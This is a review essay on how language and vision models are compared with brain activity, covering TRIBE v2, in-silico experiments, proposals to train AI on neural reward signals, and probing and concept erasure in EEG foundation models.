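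The results for auditory cortex are less clear-cut than the essay suggests. When Oota and colleagues removed features individually, removing the number of letters cut the text models' score there by more than 30%, and removing the number of words cut it by more than 25%, but neither eliminated the prediction. The drop was much larger in early visual cortex during reading, where removing the number of letters from BERT cut the score by 80 to 100%. Unless Toneva is referring to a later experiment, several correlated features together seem to produce the text models' score in auditory cortex, with letter count the largest contributor among the textual features.

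The "word length" that the researchers removed was the number of letters in the words spoken during each two-second scan. This number rises when the speaker talks faster or pauses less, even if the words don't get longer. Part of what text models share with auditory cortex may simply be the amount of speech in each scan.

### What removing a feature can show

To see how to read these drops, suppose that letter count L and sound count S correlate at 0.8 across the scans of a story, and that a noiseless voxel tracks S exactly. Both counts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

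One model encodes only L and has no information about sound. Its predictions correlate with the voxel's activity at 0.8, so they explain 64% of the variance, more than twice the share the original TRIBE explained on average. When a researcher removes L from the model's states, the score falls to 0.

Another model encodes S, so it starts with a perfect score of 1. The part of S that L predicts is 0.8L, and removing it leaves S − 0.8L, which has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The correlation between this remainder and the voxel is

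(1 − 0.8²) / √0.36 = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6

After the removal, the model that encodes sounds still predicts the voxel, but the model that encodes letters does not. The word-length experiment uses this logic, which works well when a score falls to zero.

A partial drop is harder to interpret. The model that encodes sounds lost 40% of its score even though it represents exactly what the voxel does, because removing letter count also removes everything that letters and sounds have in common. In the real experiment, removing letter count also lowered the speech models' scores in auditory cortex by more than 30%, although those models do process sound. A drop of about a third could therefore come from a model that relies on letters or from one that doesn't.

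A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by choosing stimuli that break the correlation. "Though" has six letters and two phonemes, while "box" has three letters and four phonemes. A model that relies on letter count would predict a stronger response to "though", but a voxel that tracks phonemes would respond more to "box". Ordinary stories contain too few such words to separate the two features. Natural stimuli make people's brains behave more normally in the scanner, but they also preserve the correlations of normal language.

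### Predicting the model from the brain

A brain score measures how well a model's internal states predict brain activity, so it doesn't measure what else the model contains. Researchers at York University in Toronto, including Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, tested the reverse, how well brain activity predicts the internal features of vision models. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, they used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of things such as bears, chairs and faces, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions. The models' states predicted the activity of recorded primate neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' internal features poorly.

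This result is hard to explain by sparse recording alone. Researchers record only some of the neurons in a region and may have missed the ones that would have predicted the remaining features, but Kar reports that the imbalance did not appear when the group compared the neurons of one brain with those of another. He also says that the parts of a model that match the brain are better at predicting human behaviour, so the test can help researchers decide which parts to study. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on these models without such checks could lead to misleading conclusions in neuroscience.

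Reverse prediction would probably also have raised suspicions in the word-length case, because neurons in auditory cortex should predict a text model's features for grammar or topic poorly. But reverse prediction would not have identified letter count as the cause, so the two tests complement each other.

### The large encoding models of 2026

In March, Meta released TRIBE v2, a much larger successor to TRIBE. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and mentions a dataset of more than 700 volunteers. Most of them were not used to train it. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data came from 25 people, scanned for a total of 452 hours. Another 695 people, with 666 hours of recordings, were used only to test the model. Testing on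 so many new people is a strength of the study because it shows how well the model does on people it was never fitted to.

TRIBE v2 follows the original design. Its input comes from three frozen models: Llama 3.2 for the transcript, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 for the sound and V-JEPA 2 for the video. Twice a second, it compresses each model's states to 384 numbers and joins the three lists. An eight-layer transformer combines this information across 100 seconds, and a linear layer with separate weights for each person then predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortical surface. TRIBE v2 also predicts activity in 8,802 voxels in deeper structures, but its scores there are two to three times lower. In a tenth of training steps, a shared layer replaces the personal one so that the finished model can predict the average response of people it has no data on.

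In the Human Connectome Project's recordings of 176 people watching films, the model's predictions correlated with the group's average response at about 0.4, roughly twice the correlation between a typical individual's recording and that average. The model can match the average better than an individual does because each person's recording contains noise that the model's predictions lack. The 0.4 is a raw correlation with an average over many people, so it isn't comparable with the original TRIBE's 0.54, which was a noise-normalised score for four individuals.

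TRIBE v2 beat a linear model built on the same inputs in every dataset, and its accuracy rose without a plateau as d'Ascoli and colleagues added training data. Researchers normally use a linear map to compute brain scores so that they can attribute accurate predictions to the states they are studying. But the transformer in TRIBE v2 learned from brain data and can compute new features, so a good prediction is weak evidence that Llama or V-JEPA represents anything as the brain does.

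Some of the model's computations clearly differ from the brain's. Its audio component processes 60 seconds of sound at a time, so its state at any moment reflects sounds the listener has not heard yet, as d'Ascoli and colleagues state in their description of the method. A brain can predict upcoming sounds but has no access to them. The accuracy figures do not show this difference.

To show that TRIBE v2 learned something interpretable, d'Ascoli and colleagues applied independent component analysis, which splits data into statistically independent patterns, to the model's final layer. The top five patterns resembled well-known networks: primary auditory cortex, the language network, a motion area, the visual system and the default mode network, which is most active when people are not concentrating on a task. This is a useful check on the model's output but weak evidence about the rest of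 the model, because training fits the final layer directly to the scans. If brain regions tend to be active together in the scans, the final layer's weights will reflect that however the earlier layers work.

Stanford University is just starting an even larger project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, with money from private donors. That would be about 30 times as much data as TRIBE v2 learned from. The same people will be recorded with both fMRI, in a powerful 7-tesla scanner, and wearable MEG sensors, so the data should be detailed in both space and time.

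Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model behaviour, a limitation that these tasks partly address.

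The project also has a bold hypothesis, called super-resolution, that a model trained to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour together will predict brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings it learned from, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could measure. This may be partly true, since each type of data rules out some possibilities that the others allow. But an fMRI voxel averages over a million or more cells, and a huge number of activity patterns in those cells would give the same average. The planned tests on new conditions, on other groups' datasets and against simpler models will measure how well the model predicts, but checking whether the fine detail is real will require comparing it with recordings from implanted electrodes.

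### Experiments on simulated brains

Once a model predicts brain responses to any video or sound, a researcher can show it the stimuli from an experiment and analyse the predicted scans as though they came from people. Neuroscientists call this in-silico experimentation. In its announcement, Meta claims that TRIBE v2 lets researchers "test theories without requiring human subjects", but later makes the weaker claim that not every experiment will need them.

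d'Ascoli and colleagues tried this on classic experiments for which they had real results. They presented TRIBE v2 with images for one second each, eight seconds apart, which is nothing like the films in its training data. The predicted response peaked five seconds after each image, as it does in people. Faces, places, bodies and written words each produced extra activity in the region that neuroscientists associate with them. The language experiments worked too. Sentences produced more left-sided activity than lists of words, and complex sentences activated Broca's area, a region linked to grammar, more than simple ones.

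These results are impressive for a model that had no training on such experiments. But neuroscientists already knew all of these findings, and the model does not reproduce some equally basic ones. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested TRIBE v2 for three of them. In people, each side of the early visual cortex responds to the opposite half of the visual field, and neighbouring points in the field map to neighbouring points on the cortex. Primary auditory cortex has a similar map of sound frequency. A region called MT+ responds especially to motion.

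Strawa first ran the analysis on an artificial model with built-in maps, to make sure it could find a map if there was one.

| Test | Artificial model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for the opposite half of the visual field, in standard deviations | 2.73 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Match with the human map of direction from the centre of gaze (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
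| Spread of preferred sound frequencies in auditory cortex | 2.0 octaves | 0.14 octaves |
| Stronger response to moving dots in MT+, in standard deviations | 3.95 | 4.31 |

TRIBE v2 correctly placed motion sensitivity in MT+, which covers 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of the most motion-sensitive points. However, the model had no usable map of visual position or sound frequency. The visual map failed because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole image to save memory, which d'Ascoli and colleagues expected to harm predictions in early visual areas. The missing frequency map is more surprising because the audio features are not averaged this way. Strawa suspects the cause is the training audio, which was mostly speech and film sound.

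The audit is a preprint by a single author, who checked its main results in several ways. It is perhaps the best example of how a model can predict brain activity without sharing the brain's mechanism. When people watch videos, TRIBE v2's prediction scores are highest in visual cortex, yet the model lacks the positional map that organises the early part of that cortex.

A simulated experiment could also appear to succeed by accident, as one of Strawa's results shows. Strawa used rings of different sizes to test whether TRIBE v2 had a map of distance from the centre of gaze. With the standard stimulus, the simulated map correlated with the human one at −0.13. Changing the maximum ring size raised the correlation to 0.44 for smaller rings and 0.76 for larger ones, both statistically significant. Strawa thinks the model was responding to general properties of the image that change with the rings,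 because every other test of position failed. Someone who had tried only the larger rings might well have reported that TRIBE v2 reproduces the human map.

Some settings in a simulated experiment have no counterpart in a real one. When Strawa removed the silent audio track from the videos, the share of motion-sensitive points in MT+ dropped from 22% to about 11%, although a person would hear nothing in either case. TRIBE v2 also gives the same response to the same stimulus every time, so researchers can't run it repeatedly to estimate how much people's responses will vary. They therefore can't use it alone to decide how many participants a study needs.

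CorText, a decoder from the University of Osnabrück, allows a different kind of simulated experiment. Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) trained it on fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, as described in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*. Small networks, one for each brain region, convert the region's activity into inputs that Llama 3.1 can process alongside a written question. CorText then describes the photograph or answers the question using only the scan. On a measure of caption quality, its most common score for one participant was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.87 for captions by people who could see the photograph and 0.46 for a version trained on shuffled scans.

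Bosch and colleagues used CorText to imitate microstimulation, in which researchers pass a small current through brain tissue and observe the effect. In recorded brain scans, they changed the values at the 1% of points on the cortex that respond most selectively to faces. Raising these values made CorText more likely to mention people in captions for scenes without people, lowering them made it less likely to mention people in captions for scenes with people, and larger changes had larger effects.

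The experiment establishes that CorText uses activity in face-selective areas when it describes people. In the first section's terms, this is a claim about what the decoder uses, and Bosch and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check and a proof of concept. They altered a scan and did not stimulate or simulate a brain. An electrical current applied to one area of a living brain changes activity in connected areas within milliseconds, but the test left the other 99% of the scan unchanged, so the altered scan may be one that no brain would produce.

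A real experiment would need, at least, to stimulate the tissue through electrodes, record how activity elsewhere changes, and ask the person what they see, because a caption that mentions people doesn't establish that anyone would perceive a face. Testing a prediction from TRIBE v2 is simpler, since researchers can scan people to look for the predicted difference between two stimuli. d'Ascoli and colleagues propose using the model to pilot studies and screen designs, which seems sensible as long as the study itself still takes place. Abandoning an experiment because the simulation showed no effect would be risky. A simulation of the visual field experiment would have shown no effect, even though the real effect is among the best established in neuroscience.

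### Explanations or organisms

Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience*. The researchers who built TRIBE v2 are optimistic that such models will help.

d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that neuroscience has split into specialties, each with its own experiments and its own small models, and that nobody can easily combine the results. A single model that predicts the outcomes of many experiments would give researchers one place to compare theories, and could point them to the experiments most worth running. They compare this with structural biology, where large models trained on data have replaced a good deal of piecemeal work.

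The comparison works better for prediction than for explanation. An accurate protein structure is what the biologist wanted from the model, but a neuroscientist who gets an accurate map of brain activity has something much like a scan, and still has to work out what the region is doing. The optimists' best reply is probably that a model is far easier to experiment on than a person, so researchers should find the explanation faster even if the model doesn't contain it in readable form.

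Toneva agrees that the models are worth experimenting on, but she wants researchers to stop treating them as theories of the brain. In a traditional computational model, scientists build in the mechanism they believe in and check whether it fits the data. A pretrained AI model develops its mechanisms during training, and neuroscientists who use it often don't know what they are. She therefore compares it to a mouse or a fruit fly, which researchers study without having designed it. Under this approach, researchers first find out what the model computes. They then disrupt particular parts of it, see which disruptions make its predictions of brain activity worse, and use the results to form hypotheses they can test on people.

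Because mice share ancestors with humans, a biologist has good reason to expect, even before doing any experiments, that a mouse's neurons work in much the same way as a person's. Language models don't share this ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that philosophers ask how model organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing one over another. For a language model, the justification usually offered is its brain score, but whether that score is evidence of a shared mechanism is still in question.

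Toneva proposes brain-tuning the models to make them more brain-like. This helps only if tuning changes the reasons for a high score as well as the score itself. There is some evidence that it does. Moussa and colleagues found that tuned speech models depended less on low-level features when predicting language regions. Toneva also writes that tuned models begin to process features of speech that nobody has identified yet. This is harder to establish, because when a model still predicts a region after researchers have removed every feature on their list, the remaining predictive power could come from an undiscovered feature, or from a familiar one that they left off the list or only partly removed.

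Despite these doubts, her proposal seems the more useful guide for now, because it requires testing why a model predicts the brain before drawing conclusions from it. Such tests are easy to repeat, since a researcher can disrupt one feature in a copy of a network, rerun the experiment and start again with a fresh copy, which is impossible with a mouse. It is harder to know which features to test. Toneva says her group caught the problem with letters and sounds only because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well, and she expects hidden correlations to mislead researchers in regions they understand less.

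## Proposals to train general-purpose AI on neural signals of value and reasoning

The brain-tuned models described so far learned from recordings of people listening to stories or reading. Some researchers want to record people while they judge an AI system's answers or reason through a problem, and train general-purpose models on those recordings. They hope the models will pick up values and ways of thinking that people never put into words. This is still mostly a research agenda. An early attempt to improve language models' moral judgement with brain scans found no benefit, and later experiments have trained a simulated robot arm or steered image generators.

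### What a recording might add to text

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes a detailed theoretical case for such training but reports no experiments. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for everything they observably do, including writing and speaking. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t), much as a shadow is a projection of an object. Language models learn from text, which is part of A(t). Scanners and electrodes provide B*(t), a noisy and incomplete approximation of B(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains parts of B(t) that never show up in A(t), such as the alternatives a writer considered before choosing a word, or how confident they were in it.

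The premise about actions is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis. A complete record of brain activity would contain everything in a person's actions and more, but B*(t) is far from complete. An fMRI scan might well reveal less about why someone chose a word than the rest of the sentence does. The extra information also has to be relevant. Let V be whatever the developer wants the model to learn, such as which answer a person would prefer after thinking it over. In the notation of information theory, recordings help only if

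I(V; B* | A) > 0

This means the recording carries some information about V that nobody could work out from the person's actions alone. Donoso considers a similar practical condition, that brain data are useful when they cost less than behavioural data or provide information that behaviour can't.

Mineault and colleagues made a related case in their 2024 roadmap. A model that imitates people's outputs may do so through a shortcut and then fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Developers can reduce this risk with process supervision, which rewards a model for taking the right steps as well as for reaching the right answer. This is expensive because people usually have to write or check the steps, so Mineault and colleagues proposed using brain data instead. They expected the greatest benefit where labels are hard to get, as with moral judgement, skills that people can't explain, multi-step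 planning, and states such as malice or sycophancy that may not match behaviour. In one version, a language model would generate "hidden brain tokens", which stand in for the brain activity of someone working on the problem, and then base its text on them.

Mineault and colleagues write that small experiments suggest this kind of training could make models more robust to unfamiliar data. However, the experiments they cite used behavioural data (A(t) in Donoso's terms), either people's judgements of which images are alike or their uncertainty about labels. They also acknowledge that, because neural recordings are noisy, researchers would need at least tens of hours from each person, and ideally hundreds, under carefully optimised conditions. When their roadmap appeared, nobody had clearly shown that fine-tuning on brain data helps with a problem directly relevant to AI safety.

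Since then, Moussa and Toneva have reduced the scanning that each new person needs. Merlin and Toneva tuned BERT models towards and away from brain responses. The resulting models differed in how well they matched six participants' brains, but not significantly in how well they predicted words. That fits Donoso's argument, since predicting text well evidently doesn't guarantee a match with the brain. But none of the people in these studies were evaluating an AI system or solving a problem.

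### Donoso's two methods

Developers usually teach a language model people's preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Donoso's first method, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), would also record the annotators' brain activity. For a prompt x and an answer y, training would adjust the language model π to maximise the average of

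r(x, y) + α·B_val(x, y) − β·log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r is the ordinary reward model's score. B_val is a single number that researchers derive from activity in brain regions associated with value, such as the ventral striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and α sets its weight. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference version, π_ref.

Recording these signals is feasible. Donoso suggests putting EEG headsets on annotators who are already rating answers, which would add little to the cost. But EEG mostly picks up activity in the cortex, and the ventral striatum lies beneath it. Measuring activity there would require fMRI, with annotators lying still in a scanner, or another model that predicts fMRI from EEG.

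The more speculative step is to obtain B_val for answers that nobody has read. A language model generates many new answers during training, so Donoso would train a neural predictor on the recordings to estimate how a brain would respond to each one. Donoso suggests Meta's TRIBE v2 as one possible starting point, although it was trained on data from passive viewers and its predictions are weaker for deep brain structures. Donoso acknowledges that the training data of existing models of this kind may not cover the signals that matter for valuation.

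The second method, chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), applies to the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers would show a person a reasoning step and record regions involved in controlling thought, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. With h for the steps so far and z for a possible next step, training would maximise the average of

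r(x, h, z) − γ·B_exec(x, h, z) − β·log[ π(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h) ]

This time the brain signal is a penalty. A high B_exec is supposed to mean that the step is unreliable and the model should consider another. If every possible next step gets a high penalty, the model could go back and try a different path.

Nobody has shown that a single number from these regions can measure unreliability. According to Donoso's own survey of the neuroscience, the anterior cingulate integrates rewards, errors and conflict, and also tracks how changeable the environment is. A correct step that is hard to follow might therefore produce the same reading as a wrong one, and the model would learn to avoid steps that people find difficult. Another difficulty is that people can spend days on a hard problem but only a short time in a scanner. Donoso suggests splitting long problems into shorter ones, but it is unclear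 whether the results would carry over.

With both methods, all the brain data would go into training, so people could use the finished model without a scanner.

### An early test on moral judgement

Before the roadmap came out, a small group had fine-tuned language models on scans of moral judgement. They used a public fMRI dataset from MIT, in which people read short scenarios and rated how moral the action was on a four-point scale. Another team had already reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers, one per brain region. The group trained four text models, ranging from the smaller version of BERT to the much larger DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, to predict the scans from the scenario text. They also trained the models on the common-sense questions in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. For comparison, they trained the same models on ETHICS alone.

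Adding the scans didn't consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS for any model. The larger version of BERT gained about 1% on the harder test questions and 2.5% on the ordinary ones, which was within the margin of error.

Tuning didn't significantly improve the models' brain scores either. If it didn't make the models any better at predicting the scans, the experiment can't show whether a model that had learned from the scans would make better moral judgements. Mineault and colleagues think the group may have had too little data, and the group did not regard the null result as strong evidence against the idea.

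The group originally wanted to know whether the scans would help more than the participants' own ratings. They wrote code to include the ratings but did not run that comparison. It is the most important comparison for Donoso's argument, because the ratings belong to A(t) and the scans to B*(t). Without it, even a clear improvement on ETHICS would not have shown whether a developer could get the same benefit from the ratings alone.

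### Experiments since 2025

Most recent experiments use simpler signals than Donoso has in mind. One is the error-related potential, a brief change in EEG when a person sees something go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that this response is involuntary, so researchers can collect feedback without interrupting the task, though many earlier systems needed calibration for each user.

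Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that an observer would perceive an action as a mistake, and the arm's reward was

r_total = r_task + α·(0.5 − p)

As in Donoso's first method, α sets the weight of the neural signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal and 37% with α at 0.3, but only 14% with α at 0.5. Kim and colleagues think the highest weights amplified the noise in the decoder's output. The standard deviations were 32 to 45 percentage points, so the best value of α is uncertain. The EEG came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching a robot, none of whom had seen this simulated arm.

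In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood flow. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled an agent in simple games and a robot task, then tried to decode the agent's performance from the recordings. One network scored 76.7% at separating good play from bad, but most models performed poorly on new people and tasks. To address this, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) calibrates models on part of a new participant's data. Santaniello and colleagues did not use the signal to train an agent, which they left for future work.

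Donoso cites an experiment on image generation as possible foundational evidence for using neural signals to fit AI outputs to human preferences. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten healthy people as they looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers correctly about 81% of the time. The team then used the decoder to check each new image. If it detects dissatisfaction, a language model that takes images as input rewrites the prompt, and the image generator makes a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, this loop raised the share of satisfactory images from 65% to 92%.

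The weights of the language model and the image generators stay fixed, so this is not RLHB. It is also unclear how much the EEG contributed. The EEG only determines whether the language model rewrites the prompt, which it does using the old prompt and the image. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images with the first attempts, but extra attempts might have produced much of the improvement. A fair test would also include a loop that rewrites prompts at random or every time.

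Donoso mentions one study closer to reasoning, in which Aquino and colleagues (2025) used recordings from electrodes implanted in the cingulate cortex to guide a model on a decision-making task. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changed a language model's weights using neural signals of value, error or reasoning.

### When the reward has to be decoded

If an annotator writes that an answer is worse because it invents a source, anyone can check whether the source exists. Ordinary RLHF is less transparent, since its reward model is a neural network that nobody fully understands, but people can still read its training data. A developer can look up a comparison, see which answer the annotator preferred, and ask someone else about it. In RLHB, the corresponding entry might be the number 0.7, which a decoder produced from a brain scan. Rereading the answer would not show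 whether that number is correct, and the annotator couldn't check it either, because people have no direct awareness of activity in their ventral striatum.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists AI training among the likely uses of these models and notes that developers already repurpose brain recordings from decades-old clinical research. Participants in those studies would be even less able to spot a mistake in how a decoder interpreted their recordings.

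A mistake in the decoder becomes a mistake in the training target. Given fixed scores, the language model that maximises Donoso's first objective produces each answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp[ (r(x, y) + α·B_val(x, y)) / β ]

If the decoder overestimates B_val for one answer by δ, the odds of that answer against any other rise by a factor of exp(αδ/β). With α = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. An error in an ordinary reward model has the same effect, but a developer can trace that error by comparing the favoured answers with the annotators' preferences.

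Donoso argues that training can tolerate more noise than a device for an individual patient, because it can draw on data from many people. This holds for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for errors that go in the same direction in most brains. For example, the ventral striatum responds to novelty and effort as well as reward, so a decoder might score an answer highly because it is surprising, and reinforcement learning would then push the model towards surprising answers. Donoso proposes measuring novelty and effort separately to control for them, but each measurement would also need a reliable decoder.

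How readable a model's reasoning would be depends on the method. Under CoTHB, the steps would still be text, so a reader could find a false one, but it would be harder to discover why training favoured a particular step. Hidden brain tokens would move part of the reasoning into a form that nobody can read directly.

### What people cannot report

Feedback that people can read may still be wrong. An annotator may prefer a flattering answer without realising that flattery influenced them, and people often can't explain how they made a decision. If neural signals exposed such influences, a reward based on those signals could be more accurate than a written preference, though harder to inspect. This is the best argument for the proposals, and it is plausible enough to test.

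The existing experiments don't test whether a decoder can recover unreported motives or difficult moral judgements. Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder to predict a button press, so its accuracy shows how well it reproduces what people can already report. Santaniello and colleagues checked theirs against ten computer players that were close to optimal. Researchers can validate a decoder most easily when they can get the answer another way, but then they have little need for the decoder. For an unreported motive or a difficult moral judgement, they usually have nothing to check it against.

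One way around this is to use later evidence. Annotators could rate answers during a neural recording and state how confident they are, while researchers time their responses. A week later, the annotators would learn about any factual errors or flattery in the answers and rate the answers again. If adding the recordings to the original ratings, confidence and response times improved predictions of which ratings changed, the recordings would contain useful information that the annotators had not reported. The result would have to hold for people whose data was not used to train the decoder.

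Developers would also need to know whether this information improves a language model. They could train one copy on ratings alone, another on ratings and brain signals, and a third on the same ratings with the brain signals shuffled between answers. A fourth would learn from the ratings plus as many extra written judgements as the scanning budget could buy. New participants would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The fourth copy is the hardest to beat. If the model trained on brain signals doesn't beat it, developers would do better to spend the money on written judgements, which they can read.

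## Probes, erasure and patching: what information a model holds and what it uses

A developer who trained a language model on rewards from a brain decoder would want to know what the decoder responded to, for example whether it tracked how good an answer was or only how surprising it was. A probe can show whether the decoder holds information about surprise, but not whether that information affects the output. Testing that requires changing the decoder's internal activity, either by erasing the information or by swapping in activity from another recording. In 2026, one group tried erasure on EEG models for clinical tasks, and another tried swapping on a decoder that turns brain activity into speech. The EEG results support a fairly broad claim about what the models use, but the speech results are harder to rely on because some of the numbers are inconsistent with each other.

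### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a chosen feature from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. Researchers freeze the model, run many recordings through it, and save one layer's activity h for each recording. If z is the feature's true value, such as the power of slow waves in that recording, they fit weights w and a constant b so that the prediction

ẑ = wᵀh + b

comes as close to z as possible. They then test the probe on new recordings, usually with

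R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of z. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

The probe, like the head in brain-tuning, is linear because a more powerful one might compute the feature itself. Papers on EEG foundation models also use "linear probing" to mean testing how good a model is by training a linear classifier on the frozen model's activity to do a clinical task. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term this way. A high score shows that the activity is useful for the task, but not which features of the EEG the activity contains.

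A model can hold information without using it. Suppose a seizure detector's last layer has two units, one tracking the strength of a seizure discharge and the other tracking the patient's age, and the output is 3 × (discharge) + 0 × (age). A probe will recover the patient's age perfectly, although changing the age unit never changes the output. Real models also carry unused information. A foundation model that learns to fill in missing stretches of EEG has to keep track of many properties of the signal, but a particular diagnosis may need only a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a large amount of information in language models, and warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from it.

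Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, found a clear case in LaBraM, a model that attaches a learned position code to each electrode's signal. They shuffled the codes but not the signals, so a signal from the left side of the head might be paired with a code for the back. The task was to tell which of four movements a person was imagining, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

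| Model | Shift in internal activity, relative to its original size | Accuracy before shuffling | Accuracy after shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaBraM | 81% | 35.4% | 34.3% |
| REVE | 71% | 45.5% | 34.0% |
| CSBrain | 89% | 44.0% | 33.7% |

Shuffling changed LaBraM's internal activity a great deal but lowered its accuracy by only about one point, while the other two models lost 10 to 12 points. All three ended up at about 34% accuracy, which suggests that LaBraM's predictions had gained almost nothing from electrode positions. But Avramidis and colleagues kept the models frozen and trained only a linear readout. Fine-tuning all of LaBraM might lead it to use the position information, so whether a model uses a feature can depend on how researchers adapt it to the task.

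They found a similar gap in seizure detection. LaBraM's activity clearly distinguished real EEG from an artificial version with nearly the same frequency content but a scrambled waveform, so it held information about the waveform's shape. A detector that relied on this information should respond more to seizure-like waveforms than to noise. When the researchers added artificial seizure patterns to normal recordings, LaBraM's estimated probability of a seizure rose by 0.13 for one pattern and 0.06 for another, but it also rose by 0.12 when they added noise of the same power. Of the five models, only REVE responded to seizure patterns much more specifically than a simple measure of frequency content did. The recordings came from four patients, so the models' ranking could easily change with more data.

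### Erasing a feature

Concept erasure removes from a layer's activity the information about a feature that a linear probe could read. Researchers then run the rest of the model unchanged on the edited activity and measure how much worse it performs.

For a feature with a single value, let Σ_hz be the list of covariances between each unit's activity and the feature. Scaling this list to length 1 gives a direction u. With μ for the average activity, the edited activity is

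h′ = h − u uᵀ(h − μ)

The term uᵀ(h − μ) measures how far the activity lies from its average along u, and the formula subtracts that amount in the direction of u. The covariance between h′ and the feature is then Σ_hz − u uᵀΣ_hz, which is zero because u points the same way as Σ_hz. On the data used to fit the eraser, no linear probe can then do better than always guessing the feature's average. If several numbers describe the feature, a matrix U of perpendicular directions replaces u, and the formula becomes h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ).

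Oota and colleagues used a closely related method to subtract the effect of letter count from language models' states. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the standard method of linear erasure, also derives a version for cases where researchers know the feature's value for every example. This version subtracts whatever the feature predicts about the activity. After subtracting the effect of letter count, Oota and colleagues recomputed a brain score, whereas the erasure studies here measure the effect on the model's own output.

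Almost any damage to a layer can make a model perform worse, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the model used the feature. Researchers can compare the drop with what happens under three controls:

- Random subspace: erase the same number of randomly chosen directions. This measures how much the model suffers from losing any part of its activity.
- Shuffled pairing: assign each recording the feature value of a different recording, then fit the eraser again. The values stay realistic, but their connection to the recordings is gone.
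- Noise target: fit the eraser to random numbers instead of the feature.

The random subspace is the easiest control to beat. Erasing six random directions from a layer of 200 units removes about 3% of the layer's variation on average. A real feature's directions often lie where the activity varies most, so removing them can do far more damage, whatever the feature is. Shuffled and noise targets are usually tougher controls. They correlate with the activity only by chance, but chance correlations are largest where the activity varies most, so erasing these targets also tends to remove high-variance directions.

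### The audit of 63 EEG features

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (May 2026), which the first section introduced, applies probes and erasure to the foundation models CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM. The five tasks are detecting depression, detecting stress during mental arithmetic, scoring sleep stages, detecting seizures and classifying types of seizure. The three models, five tasks and 63 hand-crafted features give the 945 combinations.

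For each combination, the researchers probed all 12 layers and picked the one where the feature was easiest to read. They erased the feature from that layer and measured the change in performance on test data from people not in the training set. They counted a feature as used if the drop in performance was statistically significant and larger than the drop from erasing a random subspace.

| Result | Combinations | Share |
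| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded only | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

In total, 89.6% of the combinations counted as encoded. The threshold was low, since a probe needed an R² of just 0.04 and a score 0.01 above those of probes trained on shuffled or random targets. But the best layer also had to beat the second-best by at least 0.002, so a feature that two layers carried equally well would count as not encoded. Features of the frequency spectrum typically scored between 0.7 and 0.85, while correlations between channels were harder to decode.

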